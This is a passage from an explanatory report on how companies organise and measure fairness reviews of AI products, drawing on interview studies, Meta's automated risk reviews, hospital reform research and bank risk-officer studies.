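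At the more established companies in Ahlawat and colleagues' study, legal and policy teams flagged the high-risk products. This is a good way to find products that might break a law, but it can easily miss problems that affect few people. For example, a transcription feature that produces obscene text for a few hundred people with a speech impairment would probably look harmless on any review form.

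Products also change after triage. A tool that summarises chats for users might be low-risk at first but become high-risk when the fraud team starts using its summaries to decide whom to suspend. The rule should require a new form whenever a product's purpose, data or users change.

The reviewers can use some of their spare days to check how often triage goes wrong, and many short reviews are better for this than a few full ones. Suppose that 5 of the 100 launches they marked as low-risk are really high-risk. If they spend 150 days fully reviewing ten of the 100, chosen at random, they have a 58% chance of finding none of the five. If they spend 120 days on short reviews of 40, that chance falls to about 7%, provided that three days each is enough to recognise a high-risk product.

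Even with these gaps, triage is fairer than choosing which products to review through friendships. The director who had never needed the fairness team would have to submit his products like everyone else.

### Who must submit, who can block and who can overrule

Among the companies Ahlawat and colleagues studied, those with established review procedures required product teams to pass several checkpoints, with specific people approving each stage. One interviewee called the review "just another thing that teams have to go through", along with privacy, accessibility and security reviews. Because teams expected the review, they had to think about possible harms in advance.

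Some teams had to submit new risk assessments, fairness metrics, benchmark comparisons and other documents each time they released a version to a different audience. Senior leaders appeared to read these closely, and sometimes pointed out data that the team might have cherry-picked. Teams have much more reason to prepare honest figures if a vice-president may question them.

Meta's review procedure illustrates how much these details matter. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes the company's old and new systems, based on internal documents that NPR obtained. The reviews covered risks such as privacy violations, harm to minors and the spread of misleading or toxic content. The examples didn't include fairness between groups, but a fairness review would be part of this kind of procedure.

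| | Old system | System introduced in spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who submits | Product teams | Product teams, through a questionnaire |
| Who assesses the risk | Almost always a person | AI in up to 90% of cases |
| Who decides whether a person reviews it | Nobody, since human review was the default | Usually the product team |
| Who can hold up a release | Risk assessors, whose approval every update needed | The product team, which confirms that it has met the requirements |

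Meta still requires product teams to go through a review, but the teams now mostly check themselves, whereas assessors could block a launch under the old system. Knowing only that reviews are compulsory would not reveal this change.

The chat company could answer the three questions in a few sentences. Every team submits a form when it starts collecting data. A reviewer can hold a high-risk launch for up to ten working days. After that, only a vice-president who doesn't own the product can overrule the reviewer. That vice-president must give reasons in writing. The vice-president who owns the product shouldn't have this power because the company judges that person on launching it. The time limit protects the product team from a reviewer who never decides.

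### Meta's automated reviews

In Meta's new system, a product team fills in the questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision". The AI lists the risks it has identified and what the team must do about them before launch. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or whose teams ask for more feedback. Meta was expanding the system during April and May 2025.

Meta told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and would audit them. It told Fortune (2025) that it still relied on human expertise for "novel or complex issues". But the internal documents showed that the company was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. These areas are hard to call low-risk, although individual decisions within them could be.

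Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that the company doesn't mainly evaluate them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years working on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable to automation. She thought it could reduce duplicated effort and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, but she said people should keep checking the AI.

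Harbath's case is reasonable, because a person who reads 200 forms a year gets tired and an AI system can compare each form with every previous launch. But automating triage wouldn't save the chat company much time, since triage takes 100 of the 880 days. Full reviews take 600, so a company that wants large savings has to automate the full reviews, where mistakes do the most harm.

The AI also depends on the product team's answers. If the transcription team doesn't know that its model struggles with some accents, it can't put this on the form, but a reviewer might think to ask about accents. The reviewer also loses the regular contact that helped the university's health physicists notice when a lab was under strain.

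A practitioner whose company plans to automate reviews could ask for some limits:

- Certain products, such as those that affect people's jobs or income, always go to a person.
- A reviewer can call in any product, whatever the AI decides.
- Reviewers recheck a random sample of the automated decisions, and someone outside the product teams sees the results.

The automated system would still give her a list of every planned launch, which many practitioners would love to have.

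Legal obligations didn't keep human reviewers in place everywhere. Current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that Meta had to conduct privacy reviews under a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission, but the company could still change who carried them out. In the European Union, which has stricter rules for online platforms, decisions and oversight would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters, according to an internal announcement. Both news reports date from the weeks when Meta was introducing the system, so they can't show whether more harmful features got through.

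### Why the same rule worked in one hospital and failed in another

Even a rule that senior leaders support may change nothing. In 2003, a new regulation limited surgical residents (trainee surgeons) in the United States to 80 hours of work a week, down from 100 to 120. Kellogg (2009), in *Operating Room*, cites a study that found first-year residents complied in only 33% of general surgery programmes during the first year.

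Kellogg spent 15 months at two teaching hospitals, which she calls Advent and Bayshore, as they prepared for the rule. The hospitals had similar training programmes, and their directors of surgery supported the change. Each hospital added three residents to work overnight. First-year residents, or interns, could go home on time only if they handed unfinished routine work to the night residents, who were often more senior. Many surgeons thought this was bad for patients and beneath a senior resident.

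The two hospitals had almost the same number of supporters among the senior residents, 12 at Advent and 11 at Bayshore. At both, interns tried to hand over work but soon gave up. Opponents gossiped about the interns to the staff surgeons, some of whom then spent less time teaching them. Supporters met over lunch, encouraged one another and persuaded the directors to restate the rule. When the interns tried again, opponents pretended to forget the work, which disrupted operations.

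The hospitals then diverged because they held an ordinary daily meeting differently. At Advent, each surgical team met in private in the late afternoon, with the intern, the senior residents and usually the night resident present. The staff schedule assigned people randomly, which sometimes produced a team with no opponents. Those teams could work out how to make the handovers succeed. For example, one agreed that the night resident would write the patient notes, but the intern could do them later in the day if the night had been busy.

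Kellogg recorded 31 of these meetings. In 61% of them, the residents identified a problem with the new arrangements, and in 55% they negotiated a solution. At Bayshore, teams met in a shared lounge where opponents might be using the computers, and at least one person they needed was usually missing. Kellogg saw no such joint problem-solving there, or at the lunch tables of either hospital.

Advent's staff surgeons gave in ten and a half months after the programme began. Supporters had shown them that handovers worked well in teams that wanted them to, and had suggested replacing the most resistant night residents with an intern. Afterwards, interns handed over routine work in 91% of the 35 handovers Kellogg tracked, compared with none of the 30 at Bayshore. Bayshore's supporters had proposed the same staffing change but stopped attempting handovers, so the surgeons there had no crisis to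 resolve.

Kellogg calls the private team meetings "relational spaces". They kept opponents out, gave people time to talk, and included people from every role whose work had to change. A company's network of responsible-AI advocates is more like the lunch tables, because its members can encourage one another but rarely work on the same launch. The chat company's practitioner would also need a regular meeting with a sympathetic product manager, engineer and recruiter who all work on CV screening. They could discover, for instance, that the engineer runs the fairness test on Thursday but the recruiter's judgements don't arrive until Friday. Once they have fixed such problems, she can show sceptical teams a launch where the review went smoothly.

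The comparison is limited because Advent was larger and more prestigious than Bayshore. Kellogg argues that prestige can't explain the result, because Advent's supporters didn't attempt the change in teams that included opponents. This is a good argument, but the hospitals may have differed in other ways that nobody noticed. The comparison also shows only whether residents handed over work, not whether patients were safer.

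Meetings aren't enough. *Status-Based Countertactics to Block Social Movement Implementation and Microinstitutional Change* (Kellogg, 2012) examines a third hospital, which Kellogg calls Calhoun, where the reform failed even though its supporters had organised. *Challenging Operations*, Kellogg's book about all three hospitals, describes the resistance there as strong and successful. A practitioner can therefore do everything that Advent's supporters did and still lose to people with more status.

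The directors at Advent and Bayshore also made resistance easier. They asked the chief residents, some of whom opposed the change, how things were going. They didn't ask residents to record their hours, because the regulator could then have demanded the records. A vice-president who announces mandatory fairness reviews and then asks product managers whether the reviews are happening makes the same mistake.

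### Whether rules replace advocates

In their review, Deng and colleagues find that fairness work is moving from individual advocates towards professional roles and standard procedures, a shift they call "ongoing—though still incomplete". Since 2023, studies have described responsible-AI engineers, designers and policy analysts, along with compulsory checklists, internal audits and oversight boards. Some employees have performance targets for documentation.

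Duran and colleagues interviewed advocates at companies that already had formal policies and concluded that such policies don't make advocacy obsolete. One advocate said that policies "reduce the burden" of having to argue for the work. But a policy can set the standard a product must meet without explaining how to meet it in a particular case. Someone still has to work that out, and many cases involve difficult trade-offs.

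Each conclusion has a weakness. Deng and colleagues compare earlier papers with later ones, which mostly cover different people and companies. If researchers now find it easier to recruit people with responsible-AI job titles, the field will look more professional than it is. Duran and colleagues asked advocates, who have an obvious reason to think advocacy is necessary.

But the two conclusions are compatible, and some of Deng and colleagues' evidence supports Duran and colleagues. Studies of finance, human resources and healthcare found that companies often formally required fairness testing, partly to signal their commitment, but rarely provided systematic support or people with the expertise to do it. The testing remained largely improvised. In studies published in 2024 and 2025, practitioners still had trouble turning their companies' policies into everyday engineering work.

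Rules would probably change advocates' work more than they would reduce companies' need for advocates. At the chat company, a requirement would bring the CV-screening model to the practitioner without her having to rely on coffees or favours. She would still have to explain why it is serious that the model passes 70% of qualified men but only 50% of qualified women, and persuade the team to spend ten weeks on the problem. Duran and colleagues expect companies to need advocates until product teams can find, measure and fix such problems themselves.

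A company that makes reviews compulsory should include this work in its staffing plan. If each of the 40 full reviews needs two more days of discussion with the product team, those discussions take 80 of the 220 spare days. The short checks on low-risk launches take another 120, which leaves the five reviewers 20 days between them for everything else that year, including any crisis.

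## What the work costs and how influence is lost

Even a compulsory review needs people who remember why the company introduced it and will defend it when a launch is late. Those people change jobs, and companies regularly reorganize, so a practitioner can lose two years of goodwill in an afternoon. She may have worked unpaid hours and taken some risk with her career to build it.

### When a reorganisation breaks up relationships

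A reorganisation, or reorg, changes a company's teams and reporting lines. "James", the intern who had to prove that a harmful feature would cost his company money, had three bosses in three months. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, he says he couldn't access knowledge that might have helped him do his job and avoid repeating projects others had already tried.

James thought reorgs were frequent because leaders had come to treat "your personnel and your corporate structure" the way engineers treat a platform, constantly testing small changes and keeping whatever improves the metrics. Other interviewees also mentioned frequent reorgs, and some said product teams found them stressful too.

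Ali and colleagues infer that reorgs also disrupt the relationships that practitioners depend on. They don't follow a particular relationship through a reorg, but the inference is hard to doubt. Suppose the hypothetical chat company moves its fraud team into the payments division. The engineer who remembers the practitioner reading 300 appeals moves to another product. The new manager has only seen her name on a calendar invitation. He finds that the team rechecks some suspensions by hand, can't see why, and drops the step to save time.

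Replacing lost relationships takes a lot of work. If a practitioner gets on well with 12 product managers and a third of them change jobs each year, she needs to build four new relationships a year to keep the same number. If each takes ten days of meetings and small favours, she spends 40 days a year on them, or 18% of a 220-day working year. She may not notice how much time this takes because it is spread across pleasant introductory meetings.

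Reorgs can also help the practitioner. An engineer who thinks well of her takes that opinion to his next team, and a manager who blocked every review may be the one who leaves. A new manager is still deciding how the team will work, and Tyre and Orlikowski found that people change their routines most readily in such early periods. The practitioner should try to meet him in his first two weeks and bring a one-page summary of what the team has agreed and why.

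### When a sponsor leaves or the budget shrinks

Several people told Ahlawat and colleagues that the backing of individual leaders had brought their teams money and staff. This let them work with more product teams and take on expensive projects, such as building new datasets. But the teams could lose all this when a leader left or changed their mind. One engineer said that the teams depended on "the whims of people in power" and that their work could be "wiped out overnight".

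The interviews coincided with layoffs across the technology industry. Several interviewees lost their jobs before the study began or after their interviews. Those who kept their jobs often had to scale back their plans because colleagues saw ethics work as optional.

Programmes can also end without an announcement. One company laid off a senior full-time employee in AI ethics, then informally asked a volunteer who already had another job to continue some of the work. The company could still say that somebody was doing it.

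Understaffing makes these losses worse. The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed often describe responsible-AI teams as severely understaffed, with too few people in design, user research and policy. The roles that do exist tend to be insecure. If only one person at a company knows how to recruit disabled users for a test, the company loses that ability when it cuts that person's job.

A formal rule, such as the one that lets the chat company's reviewers hold a high-risk launch, may last for a while after its sponsor leaves. Product managers will learn whether it is still enforced when a launch is first disputed after that. The practitioner should therefore explain the rule to the sponsor's successor before then, while nobody is asking for an exemption.

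### Cuts and moves at large companies since 2020

Some of the best-known cases involve fairness and ethics teams, while the most recent ones at OpenAI involve teams that work on broader AI safety:

- In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left after a dispute over a research paper. Gebru said that Google had fired her, and Google said that it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021, Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies.
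- In September 2022, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had disbanded its responsible innovation team. Meta said that most of the members would do similar work elsewhere in the company.
- In November 2022, Wired reported that Twitter had laid off its machine-learning ethics team, a week after Elon Musk bought the company. The team's director, Rumman Chowdhury, was one of the authors of the 2021 study by Rakova and colleagues.
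- In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI.
- In November 2023, Reuters reported that Meta had split up its Responsible AI team. Most of the members moved to the group building generative AI products.
- In July 2026, Chen, in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026), reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role.
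- In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.
- Also in August 2026, Google was preparing to move its AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of its DeepMind laboratory and into global affairs, as reported in DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The move was due in early September.

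Companies often say the work will continue elsewhere, and sometimes it may. Former reviewers who join a product group can learn about its plans earlier, but they may then report to the manager whose launch they would need to delay. Google's team is now closer to the lobbying and public policy staff, and some employees worried it would lose independence. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raises concerns about the team's access and its ability to detect threats. After such a move, a practitioner should find out who sets the team's goals and whether it can still test models before launch.

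This list makes the field look weaker than it is, because the news covers team closures but not new hires. It leaves out the growth in specialised responsible-AI jobs that Deng and colleagues describe, and Microsoft still employs researchers on the subject. The list shows that these teams are insecure, even at rich companies, but not whether fewer people do the work now than in 2020.

### Whether US politics has changed the work

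The 2025 federal order that gave low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination weakened one of the practitioners' best arguments. Another order, issued that July, required federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality", and criticised diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a source of bias in AI. Companies that sell to the government now have a commercial reason to be careful about how they describe fairness work.

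There is much less evidence on what companies have done to their fairness reviews. Duran and colleagues held their interviews before the change, and the review by Deng and colleagues stops in August 2025. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports that practitioners find their companies' fairness frameworks fragmented and unevenly applied, and that ethical principles remain largely voluntary without a government mandate. But practitioners complained about much the same things before 2025, so these findings aren't evidence of a political effect.

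*The Tech DEI Backlash* (2025) cites news reports that companies including Amazon were ending some diversity programmes. This is indirect evidence about fairness reviews, because such programmes mostly concern a company's own workforce, and a company could cut them while still testing its models for unequal error rates.

*Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) describes a journal that asked researchers to soften a paper about diversity. One suggested edit replaced "ensuring diversity" with "ensuring accuracy". A venue outside the United States later accepted the paper. The presidential order behind the journal's request covered government funding, not what journals could publish, so the editors had in effect applied a rule that didn't cover them. A nervous company could easily do the same. A practitioner asked to remove a finding because of "the new rules"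 should ask the legal department which rule applies.

Politics also can't explain the cuts at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta in 2022 and 2023, because they came before the political change in 2025 and during wider layoffs. The most likely effects since 2025 are more cautious language and less fear of federal enforcement. Nobody appears to have measured whether companies now carry out fewer fairness reviews or act on fewer of them.

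### Unpaid work and repeated refusals

Most of the advocates Duran and colleagues interviewed did not have responsible AI in their job descriptions. Many added the work to a full-time job because they thought nobody else would do it. None had formal training in negotiation, though they spent much of their time negotiating.

The advocate with the red "crawl-walk-run" table described several burdens, including volunteering, preparing a plan, arguing for it and then being refused. "Making resource requests and getting shut down over and over again is taxing," the advocate said, adding that it hurt people's self-esteem. Others also took setbacks personally, because they had come to the subject out of conviction. One felt most deflated on realising that the company could afford to spend more on the work and had chosen not to.

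Advocates with formal roles were also frustrated by refusals and small budgets, and several people doubted that they could continue in the long term. Deng and colleagues find that many studies attribute burnout to understaffing, as practitioners take on tasks outside their own roles to keep the work going. Some of their colleagues choose better-funded projects instead.

Interviews are a poor way to measure how common burnout is. They could overstate it because people who feel strongly may be more willing to talk, or understate it because people who became exhausted and left the field are harder to find. However common burnout is, when an advocate gives up, the company loses that person's contacts and knowledge of past reviews as well as their labor.

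### Speaking up and career risk

Some practitioners also fear for their careers. Four of the 25 people in Ali and colleagues' study wouldn't let the researchers record them because the subject was sensitive and they saw a risk to their jobs. "Dave", who left a company partly because he feared having to become a whistleblower, said that ethics workers might have to tell a team to cancel a launch. He thought they were often too junior for that responsibility, and said his employer didn't acknowledge the stress.

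OpenAI fired three AI safety researchers, who warned that their dismissal could discourage staff from raising concerns and working with independent experts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers*, 2026). The company defended its decision, alleging a breach of trust (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The researchers worked on safety rather than fairness, and the two sides disagree about what happened. But an employee who can't tell which side is right may decide that it is safer to keep quiet, even if the company had good grounds for the firings.

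### Who takes the greater risk

Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed said the pressure fell more heavily on people from marginalised groups. "Ayesha", a Black doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, thought those most committed to the work often belonged to such groups. She said that having experienced discrimination makes the work "hit differently". She often felt she had to speak up when something terrible was happening, even outside her own team.

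She also had less freedom in how she responded to hostility. Some of the pushback in professional settings reminded her of white supremacist threads on Reddit, but she felt that her position prevented her from shutting it down, so she had to stay diplomatic. Her job requires this effort, while a white male colleague's may not, and it won't appear in performance reviews.

The advocate who grew up in East Africa had a similar experience when the executive heard a business case as an accusation of racism. Duran and colleagues give this as an example of people using an advocate's identity against the advocate's goals. Elsewhere, the same background had helped the advocate start a team working on globally inclusive data. An advocate who tells a personal story can't be sure which reaction it will get.

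Nobody can know whether the executive would have listened to a white presenter with the same slides. Sending a white presenter next time might get the proposal a better hearing, but the advocate could lose credit for their own work. It would be fairer for one of the managers who helped write the argument to attend the meeting and, when the executive changes the subject, say that the proposal is about customers.

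These accounts don't show how much greater the risk is. Dave, a white man, felt enough pressure to leave his job, and neither study compared how often companies punish different groups for speaking up. But other research also suggests a greater risk. *Rapid Relationality* found that some army clinicians had fewer or slower ways to gain influence because of characteristics such as gender. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a pilot study of people who work in AI, found a gap in rates of microaggressions (everyday slights linked to someone's identity) that past diversity programmes hadn't closed.

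Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Gebru, a Black woman, when discussing these risks. Her departure from Google evidently influenced how people at other companies judged their own safety years later.

### What protects the work

Researchers and practitioners suggest several protections, but the evidence for them varies:

| Measure | Evidence | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
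| Shared ownership with product teams | Practitioners told Ahlawat and colleagues that named contacts and joint targets brought more consistent cooperation | That the arrangement survives a reorg |
| Peer support | Advocates told Duran and colleagues that networks helped them solve new problems | That it prevents burnout |
| Written decisions | Studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues found that missing documentation made it harder to pass knowledge between teams | That better records keep a programme alive |
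| Recognition in performance reviews | Deng and colleagues report that targets for documentation kept some practitioners working on it | That it works for persuasion, which is harder to count |
| Several sponsors | Ahlawat and colleagues found that a single sponsor can bring money and staff | That several are better than one |
| Protected reporting channels | None from these studies; Ali and colleagues recommend whistleblower protections | That they make practitioners safer |

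The first four have some support from people's experience, while the case for several sponsors is an inference and reporting channels are a recommendation. All are still sensible, and most require few resources.

Two sponsors are most useful if they work in different parts of the company. If each has a 30% chance of leaving in a given year, and they leave independently, the chance of losing both that year is 9%. If they run neighbouring teams, one reorg could remove both. The practitioner should also tell each sponsor what she expects, or each may assume that the other will object to a bad launch.

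Written decisions should record the reason for each agreement as well as its terms. The fraud team's entry, for example, might read, "We recheck these suspensions by hand because 15 of 100 in our sample were mistakes." The practitioner should keep the entry with the product team's documents, because if the only copy is in her own team's folder, it may disappear when the company closes her team.

If the transcription team shares ownership of the accent test, with an engineer running it before every release, the test can continue after the practitioner leaves. But it may also become a routine that nobody thinks about, so the team should name someone who must respond when the accuracy gap between accents grows.

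### What protects the person

Before she starts, a volunteer can ask her manager to include fairness work in her official goals, perhaps half a day a week, and to agree on what would count as doing it well. Finishing four reviews and writing up the results is a fairer goal than getting four products changed, because she can't control whether the products change. If the manager refuses, she at least knows that she would be doing the work without formal recognition.

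Duran and colleagues recommend that companies make responsible-AI advocacy a formal part of people's work and help advocates support one another, both emotionally and professionally. A colleague who has had three proposals rejected can help someone see that a first rejection isn't a judgement on them. Peers can also take turns presenting to a hostile team. But peers can't protect anyone from dismissal, and a company that relies on them to comfort advocates may see less need to provide staff.

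Reporting channels matter most when the normal management chain has failed. Two studies cited by Deng and colleagues propose accessible ways for practitioners to raise concerns outside the company, but it is unclear how charities, journalists or other organisations could support them. Legal protection is patchy. US law protects employees who oppose discrimination in their own employer's hiring, so it might cover a complaint about the CV-screening model but is much less likely to cover one about transcription errors. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, a category that excludes most fairness problems.

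A practitioner who wants advice from an outside expert should get written permission that specifies what she may share. If she can't get it and the problem is serious, she needs her own lawyer before she says anything.

Ali and colleagues warn against relying on individuals at all and favour collective action and structural reform. On a small scale, an engineer, a recruiter and a designer could sign the practitioner's objection to a launch. An executive would find the objection harder to dismiss as one person's grievance, and the colleague with the most to lose wouldn't have to raise it alone.

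## Checking whether the reviews changed any products

A practitioner who has worked evenings and taken career risks for fairness reviews will want to know whether the reviews made any product fairer. Her company may only be able to tell her how many reviews took place, which is the easiest thing to count because every review produces a report, even if nobody acts on it.

### Four results to count separately

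A review helps people only if the product team accepts its advice and ships a fix that reduces the harm. Any of these steps can fail. The transcription team might agree to collect new recordings and then lose the engineer who was going to do it. Or it might train a model on the new recordings and find that the model still mistranscribes speakers with the same accents.

Suppose 60 of the hypothetical chat company's launches in one year need a fairness review, and 45 get one. Those reviews produce 90 recommendations. Product teams accept 40 of them and ship 22. For 12 of the 22 fixes, a measurement taken afterward shows an improvement for the affected group.

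| Result | Count | Share | Share of all 90 recommendations | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The review took place | 45 of 60 launches | 75% | | A dated report |
| The team accepted the advice | 40 of 90 recommendations | 44% | 44% | The product manager's written agreement |
| The fix shipped | 22 of 40 accepted | 55% | 24% | The released version of the product |
| The harm apparently fell | 12 of 22 shipped | 55% | 13% | A new measurement for the affected group |

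The responsible-AI team could truthfully tell executives that it reviewed 75% of the launches that needed a review, and that a measured improvement followed only 13% of its recommendations. An executive who hears only the first figure may well conclude that three quarters of these products are now fair.

The 13% figure can understate how much the reviews achieved. A reviewer who offers a team three alternative fixes expects it to choose one, so she should record them as a single recommendation. The ten shipped fixes without a measured improvement may also include some that nobody measured, which shouldn't count as failures. If four made no difference, one made things worse, and nobody measured the other five, then 12 of the 17 measured fixes, or 71%, were followed by an improvement.

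The practitioner can also use the counts to decide what to do next. If she gets all 60 launches reviewed and the other rates hold, she will make 120 recommendations and can expect 16 improvements, four more than before. If she instead gets teams to ship all 40 fixes they have accepted, she can expect about 22 improvements, ten more than before. Following up on accepted fixes looks like the better use of her time, though the 18 unshipped fixes may be the hardest ones, and the 15 launches without a review may include the riskiest product.

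These counts give a notice on doubtful transcripts the same weight as a fix that stops the fraud model from cutting off people's income, so she should also record how many people each problem affects and how badly. Leaders should not judge her by her acceptance rate, because she could raise it by recommending only what teams already want to do.

### Why before-and-after figures can mislead

Even the 12 improvements may not have come from the reviews. Each year the fraud model suspends about 6,000 accounts belonging to people who write in other languages. If 15% of those suspensions are mistakes, the company wrongly suspends 900 of these people. The team ships a fix, and the next year only 10% of the suspensions in this group are mistakes. But suppose there was also a wave of fraud that year and the model suspended 9,000 accounts in the group. The company still wrongly suspended 900 people,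 and the error rate fell only because the model caught more fraudsters.

Chance can also make a product look improved. Suppose the practitioner checks 100 suspensions in each of 20 language groups, and the true rate of mistakes is 10% in all of them. The worst of the 20 samples will typically show about 16%. If she recommends a fix for that group and checks a new sample a few months later, she will probably find a rate close to 10%, even if the team did nothing. To avoid mistaking this for an improvement, she can take a second sample from the worst group before the team changes anything, and use that as her starting point.

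AI products allow a better comparison than most workplace changes because the company can run the old and new versions of a model on the same cases. The fraud team could take every account that was active in March, list the ones each version would suspend, and have someone check those suspensions without knowing which version made them. If the old version would have wrongly suspended 75 people and the new one 50, the new version would have reduced wrongful suspensions by 25 that month. A wave of fraud can't distort this comparison, since both versions are run on the same accounts.

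This shows that the fix worked, but the team might have made it without a review. The practitioner can check whether the fix was already on the team's task list. Comparing the 45 reviewed launches with the 15 others could mislead, because teams that agree to a review probably care more about fairness to begin with and may have fixed more problems even without one.

### What practitioners and auditors report

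No published study appears to follow a company's recommendations through all four results. Research by Ahlawat and colleagues comes closest. Their interviewees had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. They spoke at length about finding problems and developing metrics, but the researchers list 12 of the 26 as admitting that they had little insight into how product teams made their final decisions. Such practitioners might struggle to fill in even the second row of the table.

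The last row is harder still. Ahlawat and colleagues note that even when an ethics team gets a product changed, it is difficult to assess the harm this prevented, especially with a new technology whose uses nobody can predict. That makes it harder for the team to keep its funding. Collecting complaints is a partial solution. According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners increasingly record incidents that users report, and some build internal databases of how live models fail. A fall in complaints about transcripts would be some evidence that a fix worked. Tracking complaints wouldn't help with the CV-screening model, because rejected applicants don't know they have anything to report.

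Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) found in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that 80% of auditors had made recommendations that were not implemented. They listed 438 people and 189 organisations involved in auditing algorithms, surveyed 152 people anonymously and interviewed ten industry leaders.

The 80% is a share of auditors, not of recommendations. If every auditor had made ten recommendations, and each had an 85% chance of being carried out, about 80% of auditors would still have had at least one ignored. The true rate of implementation could be much lower than 85%, but it can't be calculated from this figure. The research also covers both outside auditors and companies' own staff, whose experiences may differ. It does show that auditors' advice commonly goes unimplemented, so we can't assume a company fixed anything just because it audited its product.

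### What privacy officers achieved

Companies hired privacy specialists before most of them hired anyone to work on fairness. Scholars disagree about what those specialists achieved, and Ahlawat and colleagues summarise both sides. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan take the favourable view. They argue that privacy professionals, from front-line staff to chief privacy officers, created new norms inside their companies, partly through internal audits and dedicated engineering teams.

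The legal scholar Ari Waldman argues that companies constrain privacy staff so tightly that their work "ends up serving corporate surveillance interests". In his account, companies limit the staff's contact with product teams and give privacy a lower priority than features that make money. The staff produce extensive documents and follow procedures that don't require any particular outcome, so users get weak protection.

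Both accounts could be right, since they emphasise different results. An internal audit is evidence that a review took place, and a company that had never done one before has changed in a real way. But it may still collect as much data about people as it did before, which is Waldman's criticism of companies. A fairness practitioner who cites privacy as a model should say which of these results she hopes to copy.

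Waldman also explains how a company can get legal credit for procedures that change little. When a law is vague, the company's own lawyers and compliance staff are the first to decide what it requires. For example, the EU's data protection law accepts a company's "legitimate interests" as one justification for processing personal data, but barely describes them, so companies can argue for a definition that suits them. In early cases, judges may only mention a company's procedures. Later judges may treat the procedures as relevant to whether a company complied, and eventually accept them as compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman had earlier described this process, called legal endogeneity, in American employment discrimination law.

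Deng and colleagues suspect that something similar may already be happening with responsible AI. The chat company's 45 review reports might help it defend itself against a discrimination claim, even though 78 of the 90 recommendations led to no measured improvement. The reports might also hurt its defence, because they show that it knew about problems it didn't fix. The outcome depends on whether the court asks what the company did after each review. Deng and colleagues want regulation to require companies to show how they acted on the risks they found, and also to justify their trade-offs.

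### Banks that appointed chief risk officers

Bank risk officers are a more worrying comparison, because they had much more authority than most fairness practitioners and may have made things worse. After the US government tightened its rules in the early 2000s, many banks made their head of risk a senior executive. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) asked why banks then sharply increased their holdings of new and untested derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a currency.

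The study examined the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. According to the University of Toronto, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivative, such as those based on whether borrowers repay their debts, but no more likely to use safer, traditional kinds. This makes it less likely that banks with risk officers were simply using more derivatives of every kind.

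The researchers suggest two explanations. The first is that risk managers, who had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s, won it back by promising higher profits for a given level of risk instead of lower risk. They then favoured derivatives as a way to do this. The second, which the researchers call "organizational licensing", is that managers on the trading desks may have policed themselves less because somebody senior was now in charge of risk.

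Both could happen in fairness work. A practitioner who wins support by promising that fairer products will keep users engaged may end up spending most of her time on engagement. An engineer who used to check his own model for different accents may stop once the company has a fairness team. The practitioner can watch for this by recording which problems product teams find before her review. If they find fewer each year while she finds as many as ever, they may be leaving the checking to her.

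The study doesn't prove that the risk officers caused the risk. A bank that plans to buy complicated derivatives has a good reason to hire a risk officer first. Many Canadian banks also had chief risk officers before the 2008 financial crisis, and Pernell acknowledged that those banks got into much less trouble with derivatives.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a better test possible by requiring publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on their board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare banks that the law forced to make these changes with banks that had already made them. Since both groups went through the same recovery and faced many of the same new rules, a difference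 in how their risk changed would suggest that the committee or the officer had caused it. The study also compared banks just above each threshold with banks just below it.

They found strong evidence that risk fell after the law. But neither comparison showed that committees had reduced it, and the only evidence of an effect from risk officers was weak and suggested that the officers had increased it. A bank that hired its first risk officer in 2013 and looked only at its own figures might easily have credited the officer with a fall that also happened at other banks. A fairness practitioner can make the same mistake by assuming that her reviews caused her 12 improvements.

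The study covered only 94 banks, so it could have missed a modest effect. The banks that waited for a law to force them may also have given their new officers little power. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) measured the strength and independence of risk staff at 74 large banks. Banks that scored highly in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage investments that later collapsed and traded less in certain derivatives. This doesn't prove that the risk staff made the difference either, because cautious banks may be more willing to give them power. Both results would make sense, though, if risk officers help only when the bank lets them stop something. For fairness teams, the power to hold a launch would then matter more than an impressive job title.

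### Whether insiders make unchanged companies look better

Critics of corporate AI ethics think that employing ethics specialists can help a company avoid change by making it look responsible. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd made an influential version of this criticism in their 2019 study of "ethics owners", their term for the people responsible for ethics across a technology company.

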